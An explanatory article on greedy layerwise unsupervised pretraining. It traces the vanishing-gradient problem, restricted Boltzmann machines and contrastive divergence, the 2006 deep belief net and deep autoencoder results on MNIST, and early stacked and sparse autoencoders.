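# Greedy layerwise unsupervised pretraining: how it worked, why it was dropped and whether it was a detour

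## Why deep networks were hard to train before 2006

Greedy layerwise unsupervised pretraining, or layerwise pretraining for short, trains a deep neural network one layer at a time on unlabelled data, holding the layers below fixed, before training the whole network on labelled examples. Hinton, Osindero and Teh introduced the method in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), when most of their colleagues thought networks with many layers were too difficult to train. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montréal took it up the same year, and Bengio later described it as a breakthrough in his survey *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*.

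By 2012 the leading image-recognition systems did not use unsupervised pretraining, the technique that had revived deep networks. The online retrospective *DBN* says pretraining became redundant with AlexNet, the network that far outperformed its rivals in image recognition that year, and attributes this to larger datasets and graphics processors. Whether deep networks had ever needed pretraining depends a good deal on why they were hard to train before 2006, and on how well anybody understood the problem at the time.

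### Units, layers and backpropagation

A neural network consists of units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve. Units stand in layers. The input layer holds the data, for instance the brightness of every pixel in an image, the output layer gives the answer, and any layer in between is a hidden layer. If $h^{k-1}$ stands for the outputs of one layer, the next layer computes

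$$h^k = \tanh(b^k + W^k h^{k-1})$$

where $W^k$ holds the weights, $b^k$ holds the biases and $h^0$ is the input itself.

The curve in that formula is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which runs from −1 to 1. The other common choice was the sigmoid, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which runs from 0 to 1. Both are steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A unit is saturated when its total lands on a flat part, where changing its input hardly changes its output. The formula needs some curve because a stack of layers without one is equivalent to a single linear formula.

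Training a network requires a training set, which is a collection of examples with known answers, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves that weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Together, these slopes make up the gradient. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised in 1986, efficiently computes all the slopes at once. It runs an example forward through the network, measures the error at the output, and uses the chain rule of calculus to carry an error signal back through the layers.

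The goal of training is low error on new examples. A network with enough weights can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Researchers therefore hold out a test set for the final score, and usually a separate validation set for choosing settings such as the number of units. Gradient descent is also not guaranteed to find the best weights. It moves downhill from its starting weights, so where it ends up can depend on where it starts.

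### The vanishing gradient

Consider what happens to the error signal on its way down. For unit $j$ in some layer, backpropagation computes

$$\delta_j = f'(u_j)\sum_i w_{ij}\,\delta_i$$

where the $\delta_i$ are the error signals of the units one layer up, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from $j$ to $i$, and $f'(u_j)$ is the slope of unit $j$'s curve at its current total. So every layer multiplies the signal by a weight and by a slope.

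The slope of a sigmoid is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which peaks at 1/4 when the unit's output is 1/2. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope at each layer, so five layers of sigmoid units scale the signal along any one path by at most $(1/4)^5 = 1/1024$, ignoring the weights. If the five units have outputs of 0.9, each slope is 0.09 and the product is about 1/169,000. The change in a weight is proportional to the error signal that reaches it, so the weights nearest the input barely change while those at the top change at a normal pace.

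Sepp Hochreiter worked this out in his 1991 diploma thesis, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) credit with showing that error signals either blow up or vanish exponentially. His paper *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* set out the argument again and explained why the obvious remedies fail. A weight has to reach 4 in absolute size to cancel a slope of 1/4, and weights are normally much smaller at the start of training, so the problem is worst then. Bigger weights do not solve it, because they push the units into saturation, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate (the size of each downhill step) does not help either, because it enlarges the steps of all the weights alike and leaves the ratio between strong and weak signals unchanged.

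The figure of 1/1024 holds for a single path through the network, but the signal that reaches a low unit is a sum over many paths. Hochreiter grants that the expected size of this sum grows with the number of units, although terms of opposite sign partly cancel. His proof that the whole sum must decay exponentially requires every weight to be smaller than $4/n$ in a network of $n$ units, which for 100 units means below 0.04. The figure of 1/4 is also specific to the sigmoid. A tanh unit has a slope of 1 at its midpoint, so in a tanh network the signal fades only as units move away from the midpoint, and the result depends heavily on the scale of the initial weights.

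The analysis also concerned a different kind of network, the recurrent network, whose units feed back into themselves from one time step to the next. A recurrent network running for 100 steps amounts to a network with 100 layers that all share the same weights. Hochreiter compared training methods on a task in which the network had to retain the first symbol of a sequence to predict the last. With a gap of 4 steps, a standard gradient method succeeded in 22% to 78% of runs, depending on the learning rate, but it never succeeded with a gap of 10.

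Bengio suggested that there "might" be a link between this and the trouble with ordinary deep networks, and his caution was reasonable. The networks people were failing to train in 2006 had perhaps three or four hidden layers, which is closer to the gap the gradient method could sometimes handle than to the one at which it failed. On this account, the lower layers would probably learn slowly, but it was a guess that this was the main thing holding deep networks back.

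### What people believed about depth

Researchers still had reasons to want more layers. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006) point out in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that computing parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of $d$ bits is odd, takes on the order of $d^2$ parameters with one hidden layer but only on the order of $d$ with $d$ layers. A method that judges new cases purely by their closeness to stored ones needs on the order of $2^d$ examples, or about a million for 20 bits. Parity is an extreme case chosen to make the point, and it doesn't show whether recognising a handwritten 7 requires depth. But animal brains process images in many stages, and neural network researchers had wanted for decades to build networks that do the same.

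Bengio and colleagues described the common view that, in practice, deep networks were generally no better than networks with one or two hidden layers and often worse. They added that people had seldom reported this because it was a negative result. They cited only one work for the finding, Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), which studied a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Tesauro warned that as networks grow, the solutions gradient descent finds might fall further and further short of the best possible ones.

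*A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* is an earlier example of the published evidence on depth. Tesauro and Sejnowski trained networks on 3,202 board positions, in which a strong player had scored many of the moves, and matched them against a commercial program. Their best network had two hidden layers of 24 units and won 59% of its games, give or take 3 points. A network with one hidden layer of 24 units won 57%, give or take 5 points, and one with no hidden layer won 50%. The first hidden layer probably helped, but the second made no measurable difference, so these results gave little reason to try deeper networks.

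Bengio and colleagues then ran the comparison themselves on handwritten digits. A network with three hidden layers, trained from random weights, got 2.4% of the test digits wrong, while a network with one hidden layer got 1.9% wrong. As Bengio notes, a network with an extra layer can easily represent whatever the smaller network represents, so a good solution existed and training failed to find it. He thought gradient descent from random weights got stuck in a poor local minimum or on a plateau where the slope is close to zero. He based this partly on "many unreported negative observations", which leaves outsiders little to check.

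Bengio's statement that nobody had reported success in training deep networks before 2006 is too strong if taken literally. In 1971 Alexey Ivakhnenko described a network equivalent to eight layers, which he trained by another method, and in 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber pretrained a stack of recurrent networks. Bengio himself makes one large exception.

Yann LeCun and his collaborators had been training convolutional networks by plain backpropagation since 1989. These networks typically had five to seven layers. Each unit connects only to a small patch of the layer below, and the same weights are used at every position in the image, so a stroke detector learned in one corner works everywhere. Between these layers are others that reduce the resolution. Bengio thought it almost impossible to properly train a fully connected network of that depth from random weights, and he admitted that nobody had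 really explained why convolutional networks were easier to train.

He suggested that the error signal may spread out less on its way down when each unit has few inputs, or that the wiring itself may encode so much knowledge about images that training starts in a good region. The evidence he cites favours the second explanation. Random sparse connections did not give good results, whereas a convolutional network whose first layers kept their random weights still beat a fully trained ordinary network. Either way, backpropagation could train deep networks before 2006 if the designer knew something about the data and built that knowledge into the network.

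For everything else, the leading method was the support vector machine. It compares a new example with stored training examples using a similarity function, called the kernel, and draws the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest margin on either side. Its training problem has a single optimum, so training can't get stuck in a worse solution, whatever the starting point. Neural networks had no such guarantee, and they were also slightly less accurate on the standard test.

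### MNIST and the permutation-invariant rule

That test was MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 inputs, and shows one of ten digits. In the basic version of the task, a method could not use the layout of the pixels or add distorted copies of the images. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same random way would then make no difference to the method, so this version is called permutation-invariant MNIST. The rule excludes convolutional networks, which depend on knowing which pixels are neighbours, so the task is a comparison of general-purpose learning methods.

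Hinton and colleagues collected the scores that other methods had reached:

| Method | Uses pixel layout | Adds distorted images | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, all 60,000 examples | no | no | 2.8–3.1% |
| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 150, squared error | no | no | 2.95% |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer of 800 | no | no | 1.53% |
| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 300 | no | no | 1.51% |
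| Support vector machine | no | no | 1.4% |
| Convolutional network | yes | no | 0.95% |
| Support vector machine, shifted images | yes | yes | 0.56% |
| Convolutional network, elastic distortions | yes | yes | 0.4% |

Judging by the two best backpropagation results, adding a second hidden layer led to only two more correctly classified digits out of ten thousand. The choice of loss function and a carefully tuned penalty on large weights seem to have mattered far more, since the error rates of two networks with the same depth and similar size differ by almost a factor of two. This should have suggested that the details of supervised training could still be improved.

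The deep belief net of 2006 had an error rate of 1.25% on the 10,000 test digits, making 15 fewer mistakes than the support vector machine, at 1.4%. Bengio and colleagues counted any difference above 0.1 points as statistically significant. An error rate of 1.4% on 10,000 digits has a binomial standard error of about 0.12 points, so a difference that small can be significant only because every method is tested on the same digits and many of the mistakes coincide. Hinton and colleagues trained their finished network for six more weeks, during which its test error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%. It remained better than the support vector machine, but the lead was too small to be strong grounds for a revival of deep networks.

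Researchers judged methods on MNIST partly because it did not look small at the time. In the slides for their conference talk on the method, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006) called permutation-invariant MNIST "a large machine learning benchmark task", and it was large compared with a set of 3,202 backgammon positions. The processors of the time also limited what researchers could train. On a 3 GHz Xeon, Hinton and colleagues needed a few hours per layer for the first stage of training a network of 1.7 million weights, and about a week for the whole job. They left out distorted images partly because the later stage was too slow. Training on MNIST was still feasible, and the dataset was large enough to tell methods apart, though Bengio wondered in a footnote whether it had served as the benchmark for too many years.

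Hinton and colleagues also used the scarcity of labels to argue for learning without them. A label constrains the weights only by the number of bits needed to specify it. For one digit out of ten that is at most 3.3 bits, so the 60,000 labels of MNIST supply about 200,000 bits for a network with 1.7 million weights. An image holds far more information than its label, and a network trained to model the images can use all of it.

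In the first phase of the 2006 recipe, the researcher trains the lowest layer alone, without labels, to model or reproduce the data. The researcher then freezes that layer, trains the next one in the same way on its outputs, and repeats this for each higher layer. In the second phase, called fine-tuning, the researcher adds an output layer and trains the whole network with labels, usually by backpropagation, starting from the weights from the first phase. The older practice, purely supervised training, starts from random weights and trains all the layers together with labels.

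## Deep belief nets: training one layer at a time with Boltzmann machines

In the first phase of the 2006 recipe, Hinton and colleagues trained each layer without labels using the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a two-layer probabilistic model that dates back to Paul Smolensky's work in 1986. An RBM gives every possible input a probability, and training raises the probability of the inputs in the training set. A stack of trained RBMs forms a deep belief net (DBN), a generative model, meaning it can produce new images as well as classify existing ones. The stack's weights can also serve as starting weights for an ordinary network.

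### The restricted Boltzmann machine

An RBM has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). If $x$ stands for the visible states and $h$ for the hidden states, the probability of the pair is

$$P(x,h) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(h'Wx + b'x + c'h)$$

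where $W$ holds the weights, $b$ the biases of the visible units and $c$ the biases of the hidden units. The term $h'Wx$ is shorthand for the sum of $h_j W_{ji} x_i$ over every pair of a hidden unit $j$ and a visible unit $i$, so a positive weight makes it more likely that its two units are on together. $Z$ is the sum of the exponential over all possible states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Bengio and colleagues write the exponent with the opposite signs in their 2006 report, so a positive weight in their formulas corresponds to a negative one here.

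Now take a fixed input $x$. The only part of the exponent that still varies is

$$\sum_j h_j\Big(c_j + \sum_i W_{ji}x_i\Big)$$

which has one term per hidden unit and no term with two hidden units in it. The exponential of a sum is a product, so for a given input the hidden units are independent of each other. Turning unit $j$ on multiplies the probability by the exponential of its bracket, and it follows that

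$$P(h_j = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(c_j + \sum_i W_{ji}x_i\Big)$$

The same argument in the other direction gives

$$P(x_i = 1 \mid h) = \sigma\Big(b_i + \sum_j W_{ji}h_j\Big)$$

Inference means working out which hidden states go with an input. It takes a single step in an RBM, which can compute all the hidden probabilities at once. In a Boltzmann machine with connections between hidden units, each unit's probability depends on the current states of the others. As Hinton explains in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*, the machine then has to update its hidden units repeatedly, in random order, until they settle.

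Models whose connections run only from hidden causes to visible effects have a similar problem. Hinton and colleagues illustrate it with a house that jumps, either because a truck has hit it or because of an earthquake. The two causes are rare and independent. But once we know the house has jumped, learning that there was an earthquake makes a truck an unlikely explanation, so the observation makes the causes dependent. This effect is called explaining away, and it makes exact inference infeasible in a densely connected network with hundreds of hidden causes.

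An RBM can be expressive even though inference in it is easy. Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues point out in *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2009) that an RBM with $H$ hidden units is a mixture of $2^H$ distributions over the input, one for each hidden pattern, although its number of parameters grows only linearly with $H$.

### Contrastive divergence

To raise the probability of a training input, one needs the slope of $\log P(x)$ with respect to each weight. It has a simple form:

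$$\frac{\partial \log P(x)}{\partial W_{ji}} = \langle h_j x_i\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle h_j x_i\rangle_{\text{model}}$$

The first average is how often units $j$ and $i$ are on together when the visible units hold the training input, which is easy to compute because inference takes one step. The second is how often they are on together when the model produces its own inputs. Computing it exactly requires a sum over every configuration of one of the layers, which for 500 hidden units means $2^{500}$ terms. The alternative is Gibbs sampling, which draws hidden states from the visible ones, then visible states from the hidden ones, and keeps alternating until the samples no longer depend on the starting point. This can take a very long time, and training needs it for every update.

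In 2002, Hinton published a shortcut called contrastive divergence, which starts the sampling at a training example and stops after one round. In a small example, an RBM has two visible units, one hidden unit, weights (0.5, −0.5) and no biases, and the training input is (1, 0).

1. Compute the hidden unit's probability from the input. Its total is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 0.622.
2. Draw the hidden state at random with that probability. Suppose the unit turns on.
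3. Draw a reconstruction of the input from the hidden state. The visible units turn on with probabilities σ(0.5) = 0.622 and σ(−0.5) = 0.378. Suppose both do, so that the reconstruction is (1, 1).
4. Compute the hidden probability again, this time from the reconstruction. The total is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which gives 0.5.
5. Change the weights by the learning rate times the difference between the two products of hidden and visible values. With a learning rate of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × [1 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1)] = (0.05, −0.05).

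The new weights are (0.55, −0.55). This machine has only four possible inputs, so we can check by hand that the probability of (1, 0) rises from 32.1% to 32.9%. Averaged over the random draws, the contrastive divergence step is (0.029, −0.019), compared with (0.030, −0.019) for the exact gradient. In this toy case, the noise of a single draw is much larger than the error of the approximation. The approximation should get worse as the weights grow, because a round of sampling then moves less far from the training example.

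According to Hinton, this works because a round or two of sampling, long before the sampling settles, is enough to show in which direction the model distorts the data. Those rounds move from the training example toward something the model considers more probable, and the update makes that less likely. In the example above, the model switched on the second pixel, so the update lowered the weight to that pixel.

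Contrastive divergence has produced good models in many applications, but its theoretical basis is weaker. The update roughly follows the gradient of a difference between two measures of mismatch, but leaves out an awkward term. *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Hinton, 2010) reports a proof by Ilya Sutskever and Tijmen Tieleman that the update does not follow the gradient of any function. It is therefore unclear what quantity, if any, contrastive divergence minimises.

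Larochelle and colleagues compute the update with the hidden probability instead of the sampled state, so the 1 in step 5 becomes 0.622 and the weights change by (0.012, −0.05). The average update over many draws is the same. Hinton insists, however, on sampling the hidden state for the reconstruction in step 3. A hidden unit that is either on or off can carry at most one bit of information about the input, which keeps the model from simply copying its data.

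The aim is for the reconstructions as a whole to have the same distribution as the training images, and a model can achieve this even if it often turns one image into another. Reconstruction error is therefore an unreliable measure of progress. The probability of held-out images would be a better one, but it requires $Z$, which nobody can compute for a large RBM. People usually watched the reconstruction error because it is easy to compute, but Hinton advised them to "use it but don't trust it", since it can also fall because the weights have grown and the samples change more slowly. His guide covers the learning rate, the momentum, the penalty on large weights, the size of the initial weights and several other settings. He wrote it because choosing them took experience that newcomers lacked.

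### Stacking and the bound that justifies it

After training the first RBM, the researcher runs every training image through it and records the hidden activities. These become the training data for a second RBM, whose hidden activities are used to train a third. Hinton and colleagues passed the probabilities of the hidden units to the next RBM, while Bengio and colleagues' procedure passes sampled states of 0 or 1.

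Contrastive divergence fails on deep networks with different weights in each layer, so it can't train all the layers together, which would be more direct. Even with an image fixed on the visible units, the hidden layers take far too long to reach equilibrium.

In the finished stack, the top two layers still form an RBM, but the connections below them run downward from each hidden layer to the one beneath it. To produce an image, one alternates between updating the top two layers until they settle, then makes a single pass down to the pixels.

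There is an argument that each added layer should improve the model. One can write the first RBM as

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

where $P(h)$ is how often the model produces each hidden pattern. Both factors depend on the same weights $W$, which limits how well either can fit. Hinton, in *An efficient way to learn deep generative models*, puts the idea simply: keep $P(x \mid h)$ as it is and find a better $P(h)$. The second RBM, trained on the hidden patterns that real images cause, is meant to be that better $P(h)$.

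To turn this into a guarantee, let $Q(h \mid x)$ be any distribution over hidden patterns. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log P(x) = \log \sum_h Q(h \mid x)\,\frac{P(h)\,P(x \mid h)}{Q(h \mid x)} \;\ge\; \sum_h Q(h \mid x)\big[\log P(h) + \log P(x \mid h)\big] - \sum_h Q(h \mid x)\log Q(h \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the variational lower bound. It is smaller than $\log P(x)$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $Q(h \mid x)$ and the model's true $P(h \mid x)$, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same.

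Set $Q(h \mid x)$ to the hidden probabilities of the first RBM. These are exactly right for that model, so at this point the bound equals $\log P(x)$. Then freeze $Q(h \mid x)$ and $P(x \mid h)$. The only part of the bound that can still change is

$$\sum_h Q(h \mid x)\log P(h)$$

and averaged over the training images, this is the log probability of the first layer's hidden activities. Training the second RBM on those activities maximises the same quantity.

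The second RBM also has to start with the first RBM's weights, transposed, so that it defines the same $P(h)$ as the first and leaves the model as a whole unchanged. Suppose the average log probability of an image is initially −100, and training the second RBM improves the expected $\log P(h)$ by 3. The lower bound on the log probability then rises from −100 to −97, so the two-layer model must be better than the first RBM alone.

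Hinton and colleagues came to this through the equivalence between an RBM and an infinitely deep network whose connections all point downward and whose layers all share the weights $W$. The two define the same distribution, because the higher layers of the infinite network exactly cancel the explaining away in the first. Training an RBM is therefore the same as training the infinite network with its weights tied. Adding a layer means freezing the lowest copy of the weights and letting all the others change. Contrastive divergence ignores the part of the gradient that comes from the higher copies.

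Even in theory, the guarantee weakens as layers are added. Once training changes the second RBM, $Q(h \mid x)$ is no longer the exact posterior over the first hidden layer, so the bound is lower than the log probability. From the third hidden layer on, the proof guarantees only that the bound will not fall, and the log probability itself may fall towards it.

In practice, the proof's conditions did not hold. The proof starts the second RBM with the first one's weights transposed, which requires at least as many units in the second hidden layer as there are pixels, but the 2006 digit network had 784 pixels and 500 units in each of its first two hidden layers. The proof also assumes exact gradients. Hinton and colleagues say that contrastive divergence "voids the guarantee", although they found it reassuring that extra layers would help if each were trained patiently enough. The pseudocode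 of Larochelle and colleagues also departs from the proof by starting every layer from random weights.

*Layer-wise training of deep generative models* derives a different criterion for training each layer, under which training layer by layer is equivalent to training the whole model if certain conditions hold. The original bound guarantees less. It also applies to the probability of images, not to a classifier's error rate, so only experiments could show whether stacking helps with recognising digits.

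### The digit network of 2006

Hinton and colleagues' network had 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 500 units each, and a top layer of 2,000 units. The 500 units of the second hidden layer and ten label units, one per digit, formed the 510 visible units of the top RBM. This RBM contained about 1.02 million of the network's 1.66 million weights.

The original DBN used labels during the layer-by-layer phase. The first two layers learned from images alone, but the top RBM learned which features and labels go together. To classify a new image, one passes it up to the second hidden layer, switches on each of the ten labels in turn, and picks the one to which the top RBM assigns the highest probability in combination with the image's features.

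The layer-by-layer phase used 44,000 of the training images in batches of 100, each with ten examples of every digit. A slower phase then fine-tuned the network without backpropagation. Until then, each set of weights had worked in both directions, but the fine-tuning method, the up-down algorithm, separates them into upward weights for inference and downward weights for producing images. On the way up, it picks hidden states for a training image and adjusts the downward weights so that each layer better predicts the one below. In the top RBM, it runs a few rounds of contrastive divergence. On the way down, it generates an image and adjusts the upward weights so that they better recover the hidden states that produced it.

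| Stage | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer, 30 passes per layer | 44,000 | 2.49% |
| Up-down algorithm, 300 passes | 44,000 | 1.39% |
| Up-down algorithm, 59 more passes | 60,000 | 1.25% |

After layer-by-layer training alone, the network had a much higher error rate than the best backpropagation networks, which were at about 1.5%. Fine-tuning removed half of its errors and matched the support vector machine's 1.4%. The network beat the support vector machine only after further training on all 60,000 images.

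The 1.25% error rate also depends on how one reads the label from the network. Letting the label units settle over a few rounds of sampling raises the error rate by almost one percentage point. Comparing the ten labels exactly, but with random hidden states on the way up, raises it by about half a point. The reported figure uses probabilities on the way up instead of random states. This choice is reasonable, since averaging over 20 random passes gives nearly the same result. But the differences between these methods are several times larger than the 0.15 points that separate the DBN from the support vector machine.

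Hinton also described the competition differently in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*, where he called the same 1.25% "quite close to the 1.1% or 1.0%" of the best support vector machines. The 1.4% in the 2006 paper is the fairer comparison because that support vector machine did not use the layout of the pixels.

Unlike a support vector machine, the deep belief net could generate digits. Hinton and colleagues fixed the label unit for a digit, ran the top RBM for 1,000 rounds between samples, and passed the result down to the pixels to get images of that digit. They considered being able to see what a network has learned one of the main advantages of a generative model.

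### From a stack to an ordinary network

The probability that a hidden unit in an RBM is on has the same formula as the output of a sigmoid unit in an ordinary network. If the layers pass on these probabilities instead of samples, the stack becomes a standard deterministic network. The weights $W$ and hidden biases $c$ carry over unchanged, while the visible biases are discarded because they only matter for reconstruction. Only the output layer needs new weights before fine-tuning.

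Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Supporting Online Material for Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, did this with a network of the same size, which had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. They trained the three RBMs for 100 passes through all 60,000 images without labels, added ten output units, and fine-tuned with a very low learning rate to avoid disturbing the pretrained weights. The output units, which had no pretrained weights to preserve, learned five times faster. After 77 passes, the training loss reached a threshold they had set beforehand using a validation set, and the test error was 1.2%. Hinton gives 1.15% for this approach in his slides.

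The simpler method did slightly better than the DBN with its up-down algorithm, and it needed labels only at the end. Other groups mostly compared and copied this version of layerwise pretraining, sometimes training the layers as autoencoders instead of RBMs. They did not all agree on how gentle fine-tuning had to be. Bengio and colleagues got better results with a fine-tuning learning rate twenty times the one for contrastive divergence.

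Hinton and Salakhutdinov compared their 1.2% error with 1.6%, the best published result for a network trained from random weights. That network had one hidden layer of 800 units and about 635,000 weights, while theirs had 1.66 million weights, so the two differ in depth and size as well as in pretraining. They say pretraining makes the larger network usable by reducing overfitting, but they don't report how that network does from random weights. Bengio's group measured 2.4% for a network with three hidden layers and no pretraining, which only partly substitutes for that missing result but suggests that the pretraining did matter.

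A more basic worry is that training RBMs in the first phase doesn't favor features that help tell digits apart over features such as the slant of a stroke. Hinton answers in the slides for his course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* that many features will be useless for any particular task, but the useful ones will be much more useful than raw pixels. This is plausible for handwritten digits, because images of the same digit tend to resemble each other. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that pretraining can't be expected to help when the structure of the inputs has little to do with the labels.

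### The deep autoencoder

The paper that this material accompanied, *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks*, appeared in *Science* in July 2006 and was mostly about a different task, compressing data with an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a small layer, called the code. The encoder computes the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from it. The standard method for such compression was principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and describes each example by its position along them. PCA can only combine its inputs linearly, while a deep autoencoder can also combine them nonlinearly.

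For handwritten digits, the encoder had layers of 784, 1,000, 500, 250 and 30 units, and the decoder had the same layers in reverse. Hinton and Salakhutdinov trained a stack of four RBMs for 50 passes each. They then unrolled the stack, using its upward weights as the encoder and a copy of them, run downward, as the decoder. Backpropagation fine-tuned all eight sets of weights for 200 passes to minimise the reconstruction error, and the two copies could then differ.

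These layers shrink from 1,000 units to 30, so the variational bound does not apply, and the method had to be judged by its results. The table gives the average squared error per image for the paper's example reconstructions. Logistic PCA is a variant of PCA that passes its output through a sigmoid because pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

| Images | Numbers in the code | Deep autoencoder | Logistic PCA | PCA |
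|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curves | 6 | 1.44 | 7.64 | – |
| Artificial curves | 18 | – | 2.45 | 5.90 |
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 3.00 | 8.01 | 13.87 |
| Patches of faces | 30 | 126 | – | 135 |

A program drew each curve through three random points in the plane, so six numbers fully determine the image. The autoencoder came close to finding six such numbers, while PCA did worse even with three times as many. On faces, the autoencoder's advantage over PCA was only 7%. Hinton and Salakhutdinov argue that squared error understates this advantage because it doesn't fully reflect the fine detail that people notice in a face.

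They also compressed newswire stories. They represented each story by the frequencies of the 2,000 most common word stems, and an encoder with layers of 2,000, 500, 250, 125 and 10 units reduced these to ten numbers. With these codes, the autoencoder clearly beat latent semantic analysis, a well-known retrieval method based on PCA, at finding stories on the same topic.

Hinton and Salakhutdinov used the curves to test what pretraining contributed. The encoder had layers of 784, 400, 200, 100, 50, 25 and 6 units. After pretraining, the autoencoder's error fell quickly. When it started from random weights, it made no progress and returned the average of the training images for every input, no matter how long it trained. A shallow autoencoder with a single hidden layer of 532 units between the image and the code could learn from random weights. Pretraining still made its training much faster,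 and took less time than ten passes of fine-tuning.

Failing to learn even the training set is a much clearer sign of trouble than a difference of a few digits on MNIST. It points to a problem with optimization, since overfitting can't explain why a network fails to fit its training data. Hinton and Salakhutdinov also varied the length and settings of the pretraining and saw no significant difference after fine-tuning. They concluded that pretraining only has to find a good region to start from.

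The evidence that depth itself helped was weaker. A pretrained autoencoder with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units before the code did slightly better on the curves than a pretrained one with the same number of weights and a single hidden layer of 108 units. This advantage disappeared as the networks got larger.

The autoencoders without pretraining failed partly because of how their weights were initialized. In every comparison, the initial weights were small random values from a normal distribution with the same spread. Hinton and Salakhutdinov knew that the scale mattered, because small weights make the gradients in the early layers tiny and large ones tend to lead to poor solutions. They concluded that gradient descent works well in deep autoencoders only if the initial weights are close to a good solution, and that finding such weights takes a very different kind of algorithm. But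 other researchers later trained the same autoencoders without pretraining.

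## Stacked autoencoders and the first comparisons of layerwise methods

In August 2006 Bengio and colleagues replaced the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) in each layer with a small autoencoder trained by ordinary backpropagation, and the results on handwritten digits were about as good. They also tried pretraining the layers with labels and skipping pretraining. With these variants they could check how much of the gain came from the RBM, from learning without labels, and from training one layer at a time.

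### An autoencoder for each layer

Unlike Hinton and Salakhutdinov's deep autoencoder, the ones used in layerwise pretraining have a single hidden layer. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a code

$$y = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

and the decoder turns the code into a reconstruction

$$z = \sigma(Vy + c)$$

If $V$ is simply $W$ transposed, the weights are "tied". For pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

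$$L(x,z) = -\sum_k \big[x_k \log z_k + (1-x_k)\log(1-z_k)\big]$$

For a pixel with value 1, a reconstruction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and one of 0.1 adds 2.30. For inputs that can take any value, a squared-error loss and a decoder without the final sigmoid make more sense.

The encoder has the same formula as an RBM's hidden probabilities, so researchers can stack autoencoders in the same way after discarding each decoder. But backpropagation gives the exact gradient of an autoencoder's reconstruction loss, and researchers can compute that loss on held-out images to decide when to stop training. For an RBM, neither the probability it is meant to maximise nor the exact gradient of that probability is practical to compute.

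A low reconstruction loss also means that the code has kept information about the input. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, make this precise with the mutual information between input and code,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the input and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the code is known. The data fix $H(X)$, so only the second term can change. For any decoder that assigns probabilities $p(x \mid y)$, the average of $\log p(x \mid y)$ is at most $-H(X \mid Y)$. That average is the reconstruction loss with its sign reversed, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

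An autoencoder with as many code units as inputs can copy every input almost perfectly without learning anything about the data. The sigmoid doesn't prevent this, because it is almost linear near zero, where $\sigma(u) \approx 1/2 + u/4$. An encoder weight of 0.01 turns an input $x$ into about $0.5 + 0.0025x$, and a linear decoder can recover $x$ by multiplying by 400 and subtracting 200.

The traditional way to keep an autoencoder from simply copying its input was to make the code much smaller than the input, but the layers of the 2006 networks were often no smaller than their inputs. Bengio and colleagues recognized the risk of copying, but found that such networks still did well on new digits. They suggested that gradient descent and the penalty on large weights had kept the weights small. This is plausible, since copying in the example above takes a decoder weight of 400. Tied weights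 also make copying harder, because the same weight can't be 0.01 in the encoder and 400 in the decoder.

An autoencoder that fails to copy its input may still learn nothing useful. Vincent and colleagues trained one with 200 code units on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, and its learned weights looked entirely random.

### Sparse codes and corrupted inputs

In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (2006), Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues kept the large code but made it sparse, with only a few units active for any input. If only 20 of 1,000 units can be active, the code cannot store 784 arbitrary pixel values, so it must represent the input through patterns that recur in the data.

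Ranzato and colleagues' model has a linear encoder and a linear decoder, with a function in front of the decoder that pushes most of the code towards 0 and the rest towards 1. Training alternates between two steps. The first searches for the code that best meets two conditions: it is close to the encoder's output, and the decoder can closely reconstruct the image patch from it. The second adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce both mismatches. Ranzato and colleagues used the method to initialize the first layer of a convolutional network, and the network's error on MNIST was slightly lower than the best published result. Because the network is convolutional, this result doesn't count as permutation-invariant MNIST.

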